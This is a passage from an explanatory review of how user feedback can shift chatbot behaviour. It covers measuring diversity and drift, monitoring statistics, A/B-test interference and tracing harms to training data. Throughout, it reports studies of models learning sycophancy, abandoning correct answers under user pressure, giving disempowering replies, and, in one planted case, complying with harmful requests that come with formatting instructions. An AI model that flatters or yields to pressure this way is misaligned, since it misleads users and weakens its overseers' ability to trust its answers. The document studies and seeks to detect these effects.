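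Later evidence gives reason for caution. *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments* (Pohl, Mehta and colleagues, 2026) compared six language models with 391 people in the UK who had revised their views after reading Reddit comments. The models' simulated views changed more often than people's did, but by smaller amounts, and the models failed to rank the comments by how convincing people found them. They also got people's initial opinions wrong. Qiu and colleagues partly avoided that problem by taking their starting opinions from Reddit, but relied on a language model for every revision.

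### Did users' messages become less varied?

Qiu and colleagues looked for evidence from real users in WildChat, a public collection of conversations that people had with OpenAI's models through a separate website. The version they used contains 837,989 conversations with 167,062 users over about a year. If a feedback loop is narrowing people's ideas, their messages should become less varied, especially after the website switches to a model trained on newer human data.

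The researchers used language models to extract the concepts in each conversation and arranged the concepts in a tree of related ideas. Their main measure of diversity is higher when two randomly chosen concepts tend to come from distant branches. They applied it mainly to value-laden concepts, the 2.5% most closely related to morality, politics or religion.

The website switched to a newer version of a model three times in periods with usable data. Each time, the trend in the diversity of value-laden concepts turned downwards, according to a regression kink design, which tests for sudden changes in a trend's slope. The last GPT-3.5 switch had weaker results on other measures, one of which pointed upwards. Over the whole period, diversity fell in conversations with GPT-4 but rose in those with GPT-3.5.

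Qiu and colleagues then checked whether individual heavy users changed after the switches, controlling for time, language and other factors. All six versions of the analysis pointed to lower diversity, but only two were statistically significant. Those two use measures that sort concepts into separate topics and ignore how closely the topics are related, so the researchers treat these measures as secondary. The result for the main measure fell just short of significance (*p* = 0.07).

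Several other explanations are possible. Something else may have changed around the time of a switch, and users may have moved certain tasks between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 or to a competitor. A new version also differs from the old one in more than the age of its training data, so people may have found different uses for it. The GPT-4 data have a four-month gap as well. Qiu and colleagues describe their results as early-stage evidence and say they aren't certain why diversity dropped.

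The measure also captures what people write about, not what they believe. Two users who disagree about gun control may mention the same concepts, so users could write about a narrower range of subjects and still disagree as much as before.

OpenAI may never have trained its models on the WildChat conversations. Qiu and colleagues argue that this doesn't matter as long as WildChat resembles the use of GPT in general. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (Hicke and Tomlinson, 2026) casts doubt on that resemblance. It compared a larger version of WildChat with the conversations of about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot and found that WildChat had unusually many expert users and a lot of automated use. (Qiu and colleagues had removed 97,809 conversations that looked automated.) WildChat also identifies users only by a scrambled version of their internet address, which makes it hard to follow one person over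 time.

Hicke and Tomlinson found that individual Copilot users barely changed their habits over six months. The user population changed about three times as much, mainly because newcomers behaved differently from earlier users. Similar turnover could change WildChat's overall diversity even if nobody's ideas had narrowed. Hicke and Tomlinson studied the tasks people gave Copilot and how they wrote, not their values, so the results don't rule out a gradual change in beliefs.

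### What works against lock-in

Qiu and colleagues name two forces that could counteract lock-in: people check facts, and models have some abilities they didn't learn from people. Users may also discover new uses for a chatbot, which could explain why diversity sometimes rose. How these forces interact with the feedback loop is an open question.

In the mathematical model, new evidence alone doesn't correct people's old errors above the threshold, even though they keep making honest measurements in every round. To correct them, fact-checking would have to make people trust the AI less or give the AI information that didn't come from its users. The warnings that Vicente and Matute tested are one way to reduce trust. An AI with independent knowledge could also improve its users' judgement, as the accurate algorithm did in the experiment with moving dots.

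Another approach is to stop the double counting. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Provenance-Aware Belief Updating in Human-AI Feedback Loops*, gave two small language models collections of reports, some containing new observations and others only repeating earlier ones, with the repeats identified in the prompts. After ordinary training on the task, eight repeats in a row still shifted a model's answer by enough to raise its confidence from 50% to about 73%, even though the repeats added no evidence. Adding a penalty for changing an answer in response to repeats reduced this shift by about 90%, and the models still responded to new observations.

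The improvement persisted in a simulated feedback loop, in which a more confident model caused simulated people to repeat its claims more often. But the method depends on knowing where each report came from. A developer applying it to user feedback would need to know which of a user's opinions had come from the chatbot, and a thumbs-up doesn't show that.

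## How is drift detected, and how is it shown that user feedback caused it?

If users' judgement can shift along with a chatbot, a developer needs a way to measure the chatbot that doesn't depend on users' approval. The developer also needs to find out what caused any drift. The cause may be users' feedback, another change in training, or chance, and removing the feedback helps only if it caused the drift.

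### Fixed prompts and paired prompts

The most direct way to detect drift is to run the same prompts on every version of a chatbot and compare the answers. In ordinary traffic, the chatbot may seem to have changed only because people have started asking about different things.

The comparison also needs a reference for which claims should be challenged, since agreeing with a user who is right is not a fault. Bhattacharjee and colleagues labelled the claims in SycoDrift, their set of test messages, before any model answered them. An automated grader scores each answer on a seven-step scale from strong challenge (0) to explicit endorsement (6), and flags answers that fail to challenge a claim that needed correcting. It matched the majority verdict of three human labellers on 275 of 299 answers. Because it disagreed with them on about one answer in twelve, a developer who changed graders between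 two versions could mistake the difference between graders for drift. The same grader should score both the old and new answers.

Fixed prompts reveal only the faults that someone thought to test for, which is how OpenAI missed the sycophancy of its April 2025 update. They also become less reliable when a developer uses them to choose between versions. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) analyses a developer who tests several candidates in each round and releases the highest-scoring one if it seems to beat the current version. If four candidates are all half a point worse than the current version, and random error in each measured gain has a standard deviation of one point, at least one candidate will look like an improvement in 77% of rounds. Every released version will appear to be a gain, but true performance will fall by an average of 0.39 points per round. False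 gains become more common as more candidates are tested and rarer as the test gets longer.

That calculation assumes new test questions in every round. Developers commonly reuse the same ones, so if the current version got a lucky score, later versions have to beat that inflated score. This may make releases more cautious, but it may also keep a version in use that was chosen partly by luck.

A developer can look for unequal treatment by sending a model pairs of prompts that differ only in one attribute of the user, such as a name or a stated political party. Williams and colleagues gave a model trained with users of whom 2% were vulnerable two descriptions that differed only in the user's character. The paired prompts exposed harmful behaviour that standard tests had missed.

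Paired prompts work only if the developer picks the right attribute to vary. In the experiments by Eshuijs and colleagues, models inferred what a user wanted to hear from the tone of the message, and swapping a name would not change the tone. Paired prompts also miss any drift that affects both halves of the pair equally, because the difference between them stays at zero.

### A minority hidden in the average

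Suppose that harmful replies make up 1% of a chatbot's answers to everyone, and that an update raises the rate to 51% for 2% of users. The overall rate becomes

0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × 51% = 2%.

To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from *p*₁ to *p*₂ at the usual 5% significance level, a developer needs roughly

7.85 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₂ − *p*₁)²

conversations from each version. For a rise from 1% to 2%, that is about 2,300. If the developer knows which users are affected and looks only at their conversations, the rise is from 1% to 51%, and about ten conversations from each version are enough. Even without a way to select these users in advance, a random sample of 500 conversations would contain about ten of theirs.

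However, the developer seldom knows which groups to check. Comparing 100 different groups at the 5% level would produce about five false alarms even if nothing had changed. Dividing the significance level by 100 prevents most of these but raises the number of conversations needed to about 20 per group and version. That is still manageable, but only for traits that someone has recorded or can infer from the conversation, and accounts don't record traits such as gullibility.

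Approval ratings may rise in the meantime. If, as in the earlier calculation, the affected users approve of harmful encouragement 50 percentage points more often than of caution, their approval rises by 25 points. Approval across all users rises by half a point, which looks like a modest success.

Real ratings give some grounds for this worry. Sharma and colleagues found that rated conversations with Claude received a higher share of thumbs-up than average if they had moderate or severe potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Where there were signs that users' actions or value judgements had actually been distorted, ratings were well below average, and these users often expressed regret. Ratings were still above average where users had apparently adopted a false belief. Users can give a thumbs-down for a harm they have noticed, but someone who now believes a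 falsehood has no reason to complain about it. The ratings applied to whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a better answer.

### Variety, alarms and reward models

A loop that narrows a system's outputs should lower measures of their diversity. The most familiar is Shannon entropy,

−Σ *p* log₂ *p*,

where *p* is the share of each kind of output. In the example of the two phrasings, entropy falls from 1 bit to 0.4 as A's share grows from 50% to 92%. But it would also be 0.4 if A's share were 8%, and a jump from 30% to 70% wouldn't change it at all. Entropy can therefore miss a bias that replaces another of the same size.

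Entropy also treats any two topics as equally different. Qiu and colleagues avoided this in their main measure for WildChat, lineage diversity, by using their tree of concepts. For any two concepts, they find the smallest branch that contains both. If the whole tree holds *T* concepts and that branch holds *B*, then

diversity = 1 − log(average of *T*/*B*) / log *T*,

with the average taken over random pairs. In a tree of 10,000 concepts, diversity is 0 if all the concepts in the text are identical and 1 if every pair is unrelated. It is 0.5 if every pair shares a branch of 100.

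Another of their measures, Jaccard distance, compares two whole conversations by the share of their combined topics that appear in only one of them. If one conversation covers taxes and schools and the other covers taxes and health, the distance is two thirds. All these measures work on users' messages or a chatbot's answers, but none measures whether the answers are accurate.

A developer who checks a measure every week must also decide how large a change should trigger an alarm. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats this as a change-point problem, where the aim is to detect a shift quickly without raising too many false alarms. A classic method keeps a running total. Suppose the developer checks 200 conversations a week, of which two are normally harmful, and wants to know if the number doubles to four. Each week the developer subtracts three from the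 number of harmful conversations and adds the result to the total, which is reset to zero if it becomes negative.

If the alarm sounds when the total reaches 3, it will detect the doubling after about three weeks on average and give a false alarm about once every nine months. Raising the threshold to 6 reduces false alarms to about one every eight years but lengthens the delay to about six weeks. A smaller rise, from 1% to 1.4%, would take more than six months on average to trigger this alarm, so a monitor designed to detect sudden drift may miss slow drift.

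*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) describes a monitor that repeatedly sends the same prompts and accumulates evidence as e-values. If nothing has changed, an e-value averages at most 1, and a suitable running product of e-values has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, however often someone checks it. Ordinary significance tests lack this protection, so checking them repeatedly will eventually produce a false alarm.

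A bias may be visible in a reward model before it reaches the main model. A developer can train one reward model on this year's ratings and another on last year's, or one on users' ratings and another on experts' judgements, then count how often the two rank the same pairs of answers differently. Two reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds will also disagree sometimes, so their disagreement rate provides a baseline. The datasets that Bhattacharjee and colleagues compared differed sharply on unjustified moral claims. Reward models trained on those datasets could be expected to diverge there too, but the researchers compared only the data. Comparing reward models will miss a bias that both sets of raters share, because the models will agree.

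Sharma and colleagues compared a standard reward model, trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, with two fixed extremes. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote 32 responses to each of 360 artificial prompts designed to provoke disempowering answers. Each scoring model then selected the best response from increasingly large sets. One extreme avoided disempowering responses whenever it could, and the other always chose them over alternatives. Selection by the standard model barely changed the rate of disempowering responses in either direction, so it didn't reflect the preference for them in users' raw ratings, but it wouldn't have corrected that preference either. The grader sometimes classified similar responses differently, so the true effect could be smaller than the measured one.

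### A rise with several possible causes

Sharma and colleagues also found a change over time whose cause is hard to identify. Among more than 500,000 rated conversations from late 2024 to late 2025, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common, especially from about June 2025, though they remained below 10% of the sample. The rise roughly coincided with the release of Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.

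Conversations about personal subjects such as relationships had become more common too. But the rate also rose within the riskiest subjects, so the change in topics couldn't explain the whole increase. Users may have become more willing to say that they were vulnerable, or more vulnerable people may have started rating answers. Better models could also have raised the rate by making fewer plain mistakes. If fewer people rated Claude to report a mistake, personal conversations would make up a larger share of the ratings without becoming more common overall.

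The rise was also gradual, whereas a new model alone would probably have caused a sudden jump. Sharma and colleagues concluded that the rise probably had several causes, which they couldn't separate. Running the same prompts on each archived version would keep changes in users and topics from affecting the comparison, but it wouldn't show whether user feedback caused any difference between the versions.

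### Training with and without the signal

The most direct evidence comes from training the new version twice, with and without the user signal, while keeping the starting model and all other data the same. Han and colleagues came close to this when they compared different weights on hearts. Bhattacharjee and colleagues did something similar with automated judges, comparing instructions that stressed a quality with instructions that played it down. After 1,000 training steps, the models trained with instructions that stressed the quality scored 0.17 points higher on the seven-point agreement scale.

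In this comparison, even copies trained on identical data can differ by chance. In the tests by Törnberg and colleagues, changing only the random seed moved the result by five percentage points. A developer therefore needs several copies of each kind, and the two kinds must differ by much more than copies of the same kind do.

Removing one signal at a time can also mislead. OpenAI tests many small adjustments separately before combining them in an update. In the earlier example with invented numbers, a candid answer beat a flattering one by 0.2 with neither new reward and by 0.075 with either one alone, but lost by 0.05 with both. Removing either reward would make the candid answer win again, so each could seem wholly responsible for the flattery. Training all four combinations and recording the margin as well as the winner would show that each reward reduced the margin by 0.125.

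These comparisons cover only one pass through the loop. If earlier versions learned from users, a copy trained without this month's ratings still inherits what its predecessor learned from last month's. To measure the accumulated effect, the developer has to maintain separate lines of versions for several rounds.

### A/B tests and held-out groups

An A/B test, which randomly assigns users to an old or a new version, may not provide this separation if both versions keep learning during the test, because they often learn from the same pool of data. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, call the resulting error "symbiosis bias". They found evidence of it in a recommender with millions of users, using a test that assigned whole countries to one version or the other. The new version promoted recently published content.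 Among countries that kept the old version, engagement with this content was higher where users' tastes had previously overlapped more with those in countries using the new version. The old version had apparently learned from the new version's users.

Sharing data can even make the worse system win. In the reversed example of the two phrasings, a system that always used the phrasing with the better record got stuck on A (48% approval), although users preferred B (52%). Suppose an A/B test compares that system with one that explores by using the less successful phrasing in 5% of its answers. The exploring system uses B often enough for the data to show that B is better, and because the systems share data, the other one switches to B too. Its approval rises to 52%, while the exploring system gets 51.8% because it still uses A in 5% of its answers. The system that doesn't explore wins the test,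 although on its own it would have stayed at 48%.

Li, Wang and Wang (2025), in *Choosing the Better Bandit Algorithm under Data Sharing*, proved that this reversal can occur when the worse system explores too little. Its losses grow in proportion to the number of recommendations without shared data, but stay below a fixed limit with it. If the worse system explores too much, the A/B test still identifies the better one. Li and colleagues suggest checking the result by giving the apparent winner a growing share of users. If overall performance falls as its share grows, the test has probably picked the wrong system.

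One remedy is to train each version only on its own users' data, though Brennan and colleagues point out that this leaves each version with less to learn from and may harm one more than the other, especially if the groups differ in size. A possible solution is to compare two groups of equal size and leave everyone else out of the analysis. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) instead proposes keeping the shared pool and weighting each data point by the estimated probability that it would have come from the version being trained.

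A cheaper design keeps a single system but leaves feedback from a randomly chosen group of users out of training. If approval of new versions rises among contributors but not in this held-out group, the system has probably learned peculiarities of the contributors' ratings. But if the held-out users also like flattery, they will approve of a flattering version too. They also use the same chatbot as everyone else, so their opinions may shift just as much.

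The feedback loop's effect can be measured only if the held-out group uses a separate line of versions that never learned from users. Comparing that line's answers to fixed prompts with the main line's would show the accumulated effect of feedback. Running several lines of each kind, like the separate worlds of the Music Lab experiment, would also show how much they differ by chance. The drawback is that every line needs its own training runs, storage and users.

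### Adding noise to predictions

A developer may not know every way a system's outputs return as inputs. Wager, Chamandy and colleagues (2013), in *Feedback Detection for Live Predictors*, developed a test at Google that detects feedback without that knowledge. One of their examples is a search engine that predicts how "newsy" a result is and features those with high scores. Featured results get more clicks, which the system treats as a sign of newsiness, so their scores rise further.

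Today's and tomorrow's predictions will be similar even without a feedback loop, so their similarity doesn't show that one exists. Wager and colleagues therefore add a small random number to each prediction before the system uses it. The number is unrelated to anything else, so if tomorrow's predictions are higher where today's number was higher, the system must be responding to its own output.

In the simplest case, raising today's prediction by 1 raises tomorrow's by β. The developer estimates β as the slope of tomorrow's predictions against the random numbers, with a standard error of about

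*s* / (σ√*n*),

where *s* is how much tomorrow's predictions vary for other reasons, σ is the size of the added noise, and *n* is the number of predictions. With *s* = 0.5, σ = 0.25 and 100,000 predictions, the standard error is about 0.006, so even a β of 0.02 would be detectable. Using today's original prediction to account for some of the natural variation makes the estimate more precise.

In the pilot study, Wager and colleagues used a classifier from a working search engine and about 100,000 historical records. They fitted the classifier to half of the records, then added artificial feedback to the other half. They recovered the general shape of that feedback, even though the feedback didn't quite fit their assumptions. The study shows that the method can find a known loop, but it doesn't show that the search engine had one. The method also can't detect feedback that raises all predictions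 by the same amount, because it relies on differences between predictions.

Wager and colleagues assumed a fixed model whose inputs change, so their method would need to be adapted for a chatbot that is retrained. For example, a developer could choose some topics at random, have the chatbot use phrasing A slightly more often on those, and then check whether the next version uses A more often on them than on other topics. Because the topics were chosen at random, other changes in training or in the users would be unlikely to produce this difference.

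### Reweighting old records

Existing records can sometimes show how users would have reacted to a different version. The standard method is inverse propensity weighting, which estimates average approval of the new version as the mean of

reward × (new probability / old probability).

Suppose the old version used phrasing A in 800 of 1,000 answers and B in 200. Users approved of 384 answers with A (48%) and 104 with B (52%), so overall approval was 48.8%. A new version would use A only 20% of the time and B 80%. Each approval of A therefore counts 0.2/0.8 = 0.25 times, and each approval of B counts 0.8/0.2 = 4 times. The estimate is

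(384 × 0.25 + 104 × 4) / 1,000 = 51.2%,

which is exactly what a 20:80 mixture of the two approval rates would give.

The method fails if the old version never used B. The records then contain 1,000 answers with A, of which users approved 480. Each approval counts 0.2 times, so the estimate is 9.6%. It is this low because the 80% of answers that would use B contribute nothing. Rare options cause a similar problem. If the old version used B once in 1,000 answers, a single approval of B would count 800 times and add 80 percentage points to the estimate.

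For the same reason, the method works better for a short menu of options than for free-form text. If a new model is 5% more likely than the old one to choose each word of a 200-word answer, that answer gets a weight of about 17,000. Reweighting also treats user approval as a measure of quality, so a flattering answer that users like still counts as a good one.

Similar corrections can be made during training. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) argues that recommenders estimate users' tastes wrongly when they ignore how earlier recommendations influenced which ratings they collected. For example, a recommender may treat two people as having the same taste because it has shown them the same kinds of film. Accounting for its past recommendations can prevent this error.

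### A bend at the date of a new version

Without an experiment or a record of probabilities, a researcher can look for a sudden change when a new version appears. Qiu and colleagues did this with WildChat, using a regression kink design. *The State of Applied Econometrics* (2016) explains the method using unemployment benefits, which depend on a person's earlier earnings at a rate that changes at a certain threshold. If the length of unemployment would otherwise vary smoothly with earnings, a change in the slope between them at the same threshold can be attributed to the benefit.

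Qiu and colleagues replaced earnings with time and the threshold with the date on which the website switched models. Their key assumption was that everything else affecting the diversity of users' messages changed smoothly around that date. This allows for gradual growth in the number of users, but not for a redesign of the website on the same day. They argue that competitors' releases are unlikely to explain the results because they didn't coincide with the switches.

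A smooth curve that bends near the threshold can look like a kink. In *A Permutation Test for the Regression Kink Design*, Ganong and Jäger (2017) showed in simulations that ordinary significance tests can produce false positives for this reason. They propose also repeating the analysis at thresholds where nothing changed, which for a chatbot would be dates without a new version. If a tenth of those dates produced an equally large kink, the kink at the actual switch would be weak evidence of an effect.

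A convincing kink would show only that switching versions changed users' behaviour. It would not show which difference between the two versions caused the change, let alone whether earlier feedback was responsible.

### What outsiders can test

People outside a company can create automated accounts and record how its system responds. Early studies of this kind could show that a recommender offered extreme material, but not whether a real person would have watched less of it without the recommendations. Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) added that comparison in *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*.

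They selected 125 viewing histories from a panel representative of the US population, deliberately including many from heavy viewers of far-right videos. For each history, four automated accounts watched the same 60 videos, so that YouTube had the same information about all of them. One account then watched the next 60 videos the real person watched. The other three followed YouTube's recommendations. One always chose the top video in the sidebar, one chose a random video from the sidebar, and one chose a random video from the homepage.

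On average, the accounts that followed recommendations watched less partisan material than the one that copied the real person. The difference was small for people with centrist habits and largest for the heaviest viewers of far-right videos. A smaller experiment with far-left viewers had similar results. Hosseinmardi and colleagues concluded that users' own preferences mostly determined what they watched, and that the recommender, if anything, had a moderating effect.

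They also tested how quickly recommendations changed when an account switched from watching far-right videos to moderate ones. Far-right videos almost disappeared from the sidebar after the account had watched about 30 moderate videos. On the homepage, a few remained after 90, and the change there was slower for accounts with a longer history of watching far-right videos.

These results are evidence against the idea that YouTube's recommendations generally push people towards extremes, at least since the company changed its algorithm in 2019. They are weaker evidence about feedback loops over longer periods. The researchers treated the difference between the real person's viewing and the recommended videos as that person's preference, but years of earlier recommendations may have helped form it. The accounts also compressed months of viewing into two or three days. The study tested how YouTube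 adapted to individual accounts, not how retraining on everyone's behaviour changed the shared system.

Outsiders can monitor a chatbot for changes by sending it prompts through an API, the interface that lets other software use a model. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 such APIs from ten providers over more than four months. The researchers recorded the probabilities each model gave to possible next words, and reported a change only if their measure rose at least 12 standard deviations above its running average and passed a fixed minimum. They found 37 suspected changes across seven providers.

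Nobody had published a list of the actual changes, so the researchers couldn't calculate how many they had missed or wrongly reported. The rule could also miss a gradual drift, because the running average would rise with it. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) notes that different hardware or software, or a request sent to a faulty server, can also change a model's outputs. Such tests can therefore show that a service has changed without showing that the developer retrained the model, let alone on user feedback.

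Most tests of causation require control over the system or records that only the developer has.

| Test | What it requires | Can outsiders run it? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed or paired prompts | Access to the chatbot | Yes |
| Harm by user group | Real conversations and information about the users | Only with data from the developer or volunteers |
| Comparing reward models | Ratings from different times or groups | Only with public ratings |
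| Training without the user signal | The model, its data and its training process | Only on open models, with other data |
| Held-out groups | Control over whose signals enter training | No |
| Noise in live outputs | Control over the deployed system | No |
| Inverse propensity weighting | The probability of each option when it was shown | Only if the developer releases it |
| Regression kink design | Dated records of use before and after a switch | Yes, with public conversations |

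Another important gap is in checking a model's answers on the prompts it was trained on. Williams and colleagues note that only the organisation doing the training can do this, and these prompts are where behaviour aimed at a minority is most likely to appear.

Outsiders can do more to study the users' side of the loop. Qiu and colleagues suggest a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers for randomly chosen volunteers, which would show how different answers affect what people later believe or write. They think AI companies are better placed to run larger experiments because the companies can randomise what users see and follow them for longer.

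Researchers' access to data in 2026 depends on the kind of service. Since October 2025, the EU's Digital Services Act has allowed approved researchers to request non-public data from very large online platforms, such as YouTube, and very large search engines to study risks to society. The rules cover a chatbot only if it belongs to a service that the European Commission has designated as very large. For other chatbots, researchers rely mainly on API access, public collections such as WildChat, and what companies choose to publish. Sharma and colleagues released the instructions they used to classify conversations, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues released their code, so others can apply the same measures elsewhere. However, neither release lets an outsider trace a rating to the version of the model trained on it.

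## Can the harm be traced to particular users?

A developer can show that users' feedback caused a bias by training one version of a chatbot with the feedback and another without it. Finding out whose feedback caused it is much harder. The link between a rating and an output is usually lost at several points. Even with a perfect record of every rating, the standard measures of one person's contribution give different results.

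### Where the trail breaks

Companies pool the signals of many users, filter them and train on a sample. Meta oversampled hearts, so one user's heart may have counted for far more than an ordinary message, or for nothing if it was not sampled. A list of everyone who pressed the button would not show which presses mattered. *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) counts unclear origins of data among the obstacles to identifying who is responsible for a harm. It builds on co-author Helen Nissenbaum's 1996 paper on the problem of many hands, which is the difficulty of holding anyone responsible for an outcome to which many people contributed.

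Ratings then affect the chatbot's behaviour through a reward model, which spreads the effect of one heart over all similar answers. Users who rate accurately may also contribute to a bias such as flattery. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that ratings which reward agreement with users who are right may still teach a model a general link between agreement and reward.

Contributions also interact, because in a feedback loop a rating changes which answers later users rate. In the reversed example, users approve of phrasing B 52% of the time and of A 48%, and the system always uses the phrasing with the better record. Early on, users have approved of A 5 times out of 10 and of B 9 times out of 20, so the system uses A. After 10,000 more answers, A's record is 48% and B's is still 45%. If the developer deletes one of A's early approvals from the log and recalculates, A still has the better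 record, so this test misses the approval's effect on which phrasing the system used. Without that approval, A's early record would have been 4 out of 9, or 44%, and the system would have switched to B and stayed there.

The log can't show this, because it contains no later ratings of B. In *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, Rege (2026) proves that stored data are in general not enough to recover such effects, and gives a case in which recalculating from the log gets even the direction of the effect wrong. The developer can recover these effects if learning affects later data only through the system's choices, the probabilities of those choices are known, and every relevant option had some chance of appearing. Recovery fails if learning also changes who uses the system, or how they rate it, in ways the developer doesn't know.

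Incomplete logs can also make harm difficult to trace. Removing user IDs before training, as Anthropic does, protects users but makes it harder to establish later who gave a particular rating. If a company has deleted its old logs, the ratings that started a bias may be gone even though the bias remains in the model.

Finally, the person harmed often gave the system no feedback. A job applicant rejected by hiring software has probably never rated its advice, though the recruiters who use it may have trained it with their choices. Cooper and colleagues argue that people who suffer harm should be among those entitled to demand an explanation, but an applicant may have only a rejection letter to base that demand on.

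### Three ways to measure a contribution

Training-data attribution is the attempt to measure how much particular training examples contributed to what a model does. The most direct method is leave-one-out retraining. If *V* is some measure of the finished model, such as how often it flatters, then

effect of rating *i* = *V*(all ratings) − *V*(all ratings except *i*).

Retraining the model without each rating in turn means training a million extra models for a million ratings. Models also differ by chance between training runs, and Ilyas and Engstrom (2025) point out in *MAGIC* that no method can attribute those differences to the data. A developer can average over many runs to measure a rating's average effect, or fix every random choice, such as the order of the examples, to measure its effect on one particular model.

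Influence functions estimate the effect without retraining. They calculate how the model would respond if one rating counted very slightly more:

influence of rating *i* = −(gradient of *f*) × *H*⁻¹ × (gradient of the loss on rating *i*).

Here *f* is the behaviour of interest, such as how strongly a reward model prefers flattering answers to candid ones. The last term is the direction in which the rating pushes the model's parameters. The matrix *H* describes how strongly the training data as a whole resist movement in each direction, and the first term converts the resulting movement into a change in *f*. To estimate the effect of deleting the rating, the developer divides the influence by the number of ratings and reverses its sign.

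The matrix *H* is the hardest part to compute. The reward model in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions* (Min, Lee and colleagues, 2025) had 42 million trainable parameters, so the full matrix would have nearly two quadrillion entries. Min and colleagues used an approximation and compressed the gradient for each comparison from 160 megabytes to 256 kilobytes. For 100,000 comparisons, the compression took 11 hours and the influence calculation took another 92 seconds.

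*What is your data worth?* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2019) introduced Data Shapley, which adapts a method from game theory for dividing a joint reward. If the ratings are added one at a time in a random order, the Shapley value of rating *i* is the change in *V* when it is added, averaged over all possible orders. Two ratings that would make the same difference to every possible collection get the same value. Leave-one-out also gives two such ratings equal values, but when either would be enough without the other, it gives both zero. The Shapley values also add up to the total change in *V*.

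An exact calculation requires training a model on every possible subset of the ratings, which means more than a billion models for only 30 ratings. Ghorbani and Zou therefore sample random orderings of the data and stop working through each one when adding more data hardly changes the result.

### What attribution achieves for large models

The accuracy of influence estimates is now a bigger obstacle than the size of models and training sets. Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, ran influence methods on models with up to 70 billion parameters and training sets of up to 3.8 million examples. But *From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites several studies in which influence estimates for language models corresponded only weakly to the actual effects of removing or reweighting training examples.

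Ilyas and Engstrom calculated the influence function exactly and used it to predict the errors of a language model with 2 billion parameters when retrained without random 1% portions of its training data. Their predictions correlated with the actual errors at 0.97, while existing methods did no better than guessing. But their method requires a repeatable training process and a fixed dataset. It predicts the effect of removing 1% of the data from one training run, not the effect of one person's thumbs-up on a series of later versions.

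For preference data, the tools are better suited to cleaning a dataset than to identifying the users responsible for the harm. Min and colleagues took 15,000 comparisons of chatbot answers and reversed 4.2% of the labels so that they favoured the more sycophantic answer. They calculated each comparison's influence on the reward model's errors, using 171 trusted comparisons as the standard. A reversed comparison scored as more suspicious than an unaltered one 71% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. At roughly that accuracy, a threshold might catch 60% of the reversed labels and wrongly flag 30% of the others, so only about 8% of the flagged comparisons would be reversed.

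Min and colleagues also searched the original labels for a bias towards long answers. Human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most suspicious comparisons to be mislabelled, 38 to be correct and 15 to be ties. Of 100 comparisons chosen at random, they judged 13 to be mislabelled. The method traces the effect of labels only as far as the reward model, so a developer would still have to show that the reward model's error caused the chatbot's behaviour.

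Whether harm can be traced depends largely on how concentrated its cause is. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* (2026) examined an open model that had learned from preference data to comply with harmful requests if they came with a formatting instruction, such as a word limit. The researchers compared the model's internal activity on each pair of training answers with the change in its activity when it began to comply. Retraining without the 30,000 most similar of the 378,000 pairs reduced the behaviour by 63%. Twenty language models had written the answers, and removing the data from the worst four reduced the behaviour by 84%. Scoring the whole dataset cost about $30, compared with $320 for a gradient-based method.

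The same technique failed on sycophancy. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied an open model that abandoned 12% of its correct answers under pressure from a user before preference training and 32% after it. Removing up to 60,000 of the roughly 260,000 comparisons used in training did not reduce that rate. The comparisons looked harmless individually. When exactly one of the two answers endorsed a user's false premise, it was the preferred answer only 10.6% of the time.

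The cause seems to have been a difference between the models that wrote the answers. In half of the data, one model wrote every preferred answer and a weaker model wrote every rejected one. The first model was 22.5 times as likely as the weaker one to give in to pressure, and the trained model picked up this tendency even though it wasn't visible in the answers. About 75,000 randomly chosen comparisons from that half were enough to produce the full effect. No users had rated these answers, so the experiment doesn't show that harm from real feedback is spread as widely across ratings. If it is, the harm can't be traced to a small set of ratings or users.

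Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, found a similar contrast when training on example answers rather than preferences. Their model often told users that their feelings were valid, although fewer than 0.2% of its training examples combined words like these. Removing the 10% of examples that seemed most responsible did not make it say this less often. They suspect that the model had learned many such habits earlier, and that almost any training as an assistant brings them out. By contrast, when they mixed 6,000 examples of reckless financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones, a language model that read every example found 97% of the bad ones. Removing the examples it picked reduced the trained model's rate of harmful answers from 19% to zero.

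Researchers in this field often plant causes because, as *Where Did It Go Wrong?* (2025) notes, nobody knows the true causes in real training data. Planted causes are also unusually easy to find, but even they can be hard to find in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own answers. In *Which Rollout Taught It That?*, Nautiyal (2026) gave a small model extra reward for answering one nonsense word with another. In a closely matched earlier experiment, retraining without the rewarded answers weakened the habit by 15 to 35 percentage points, while removing the same number of random answers changed nothing.

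The attribution methods identified which training steps had mattered, but they did not reliably identify which answers had. Ranking the steps by update size alone, without any information about the habit, matched or beat the best method in two of three runs. Scores for individual answers separated the responsible ones from the rest in only some runs, so a developer who looked at a single run could easily have drawn the wrong conclusion.

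### One rating, three answers

Better methods would not settle the question, because "contribution" has more than one meaning. Suppose a developer has perfect records of 1,000,000 ratings, with 520,000 favouring phrasing A and 480,000 favouring phrasing B, and adopts A because it has a majority.

Removing one of A's ratings leaves 519,999 against 480,000, so A still wins and that rating had no effect. The same is true of every other rating, although together they decided the result. A less abrupt rule, such as using the approval rate itself, would give each rating a tiny effect. Removing one rating for A would lower that rate by about 0.00005 percentage points.

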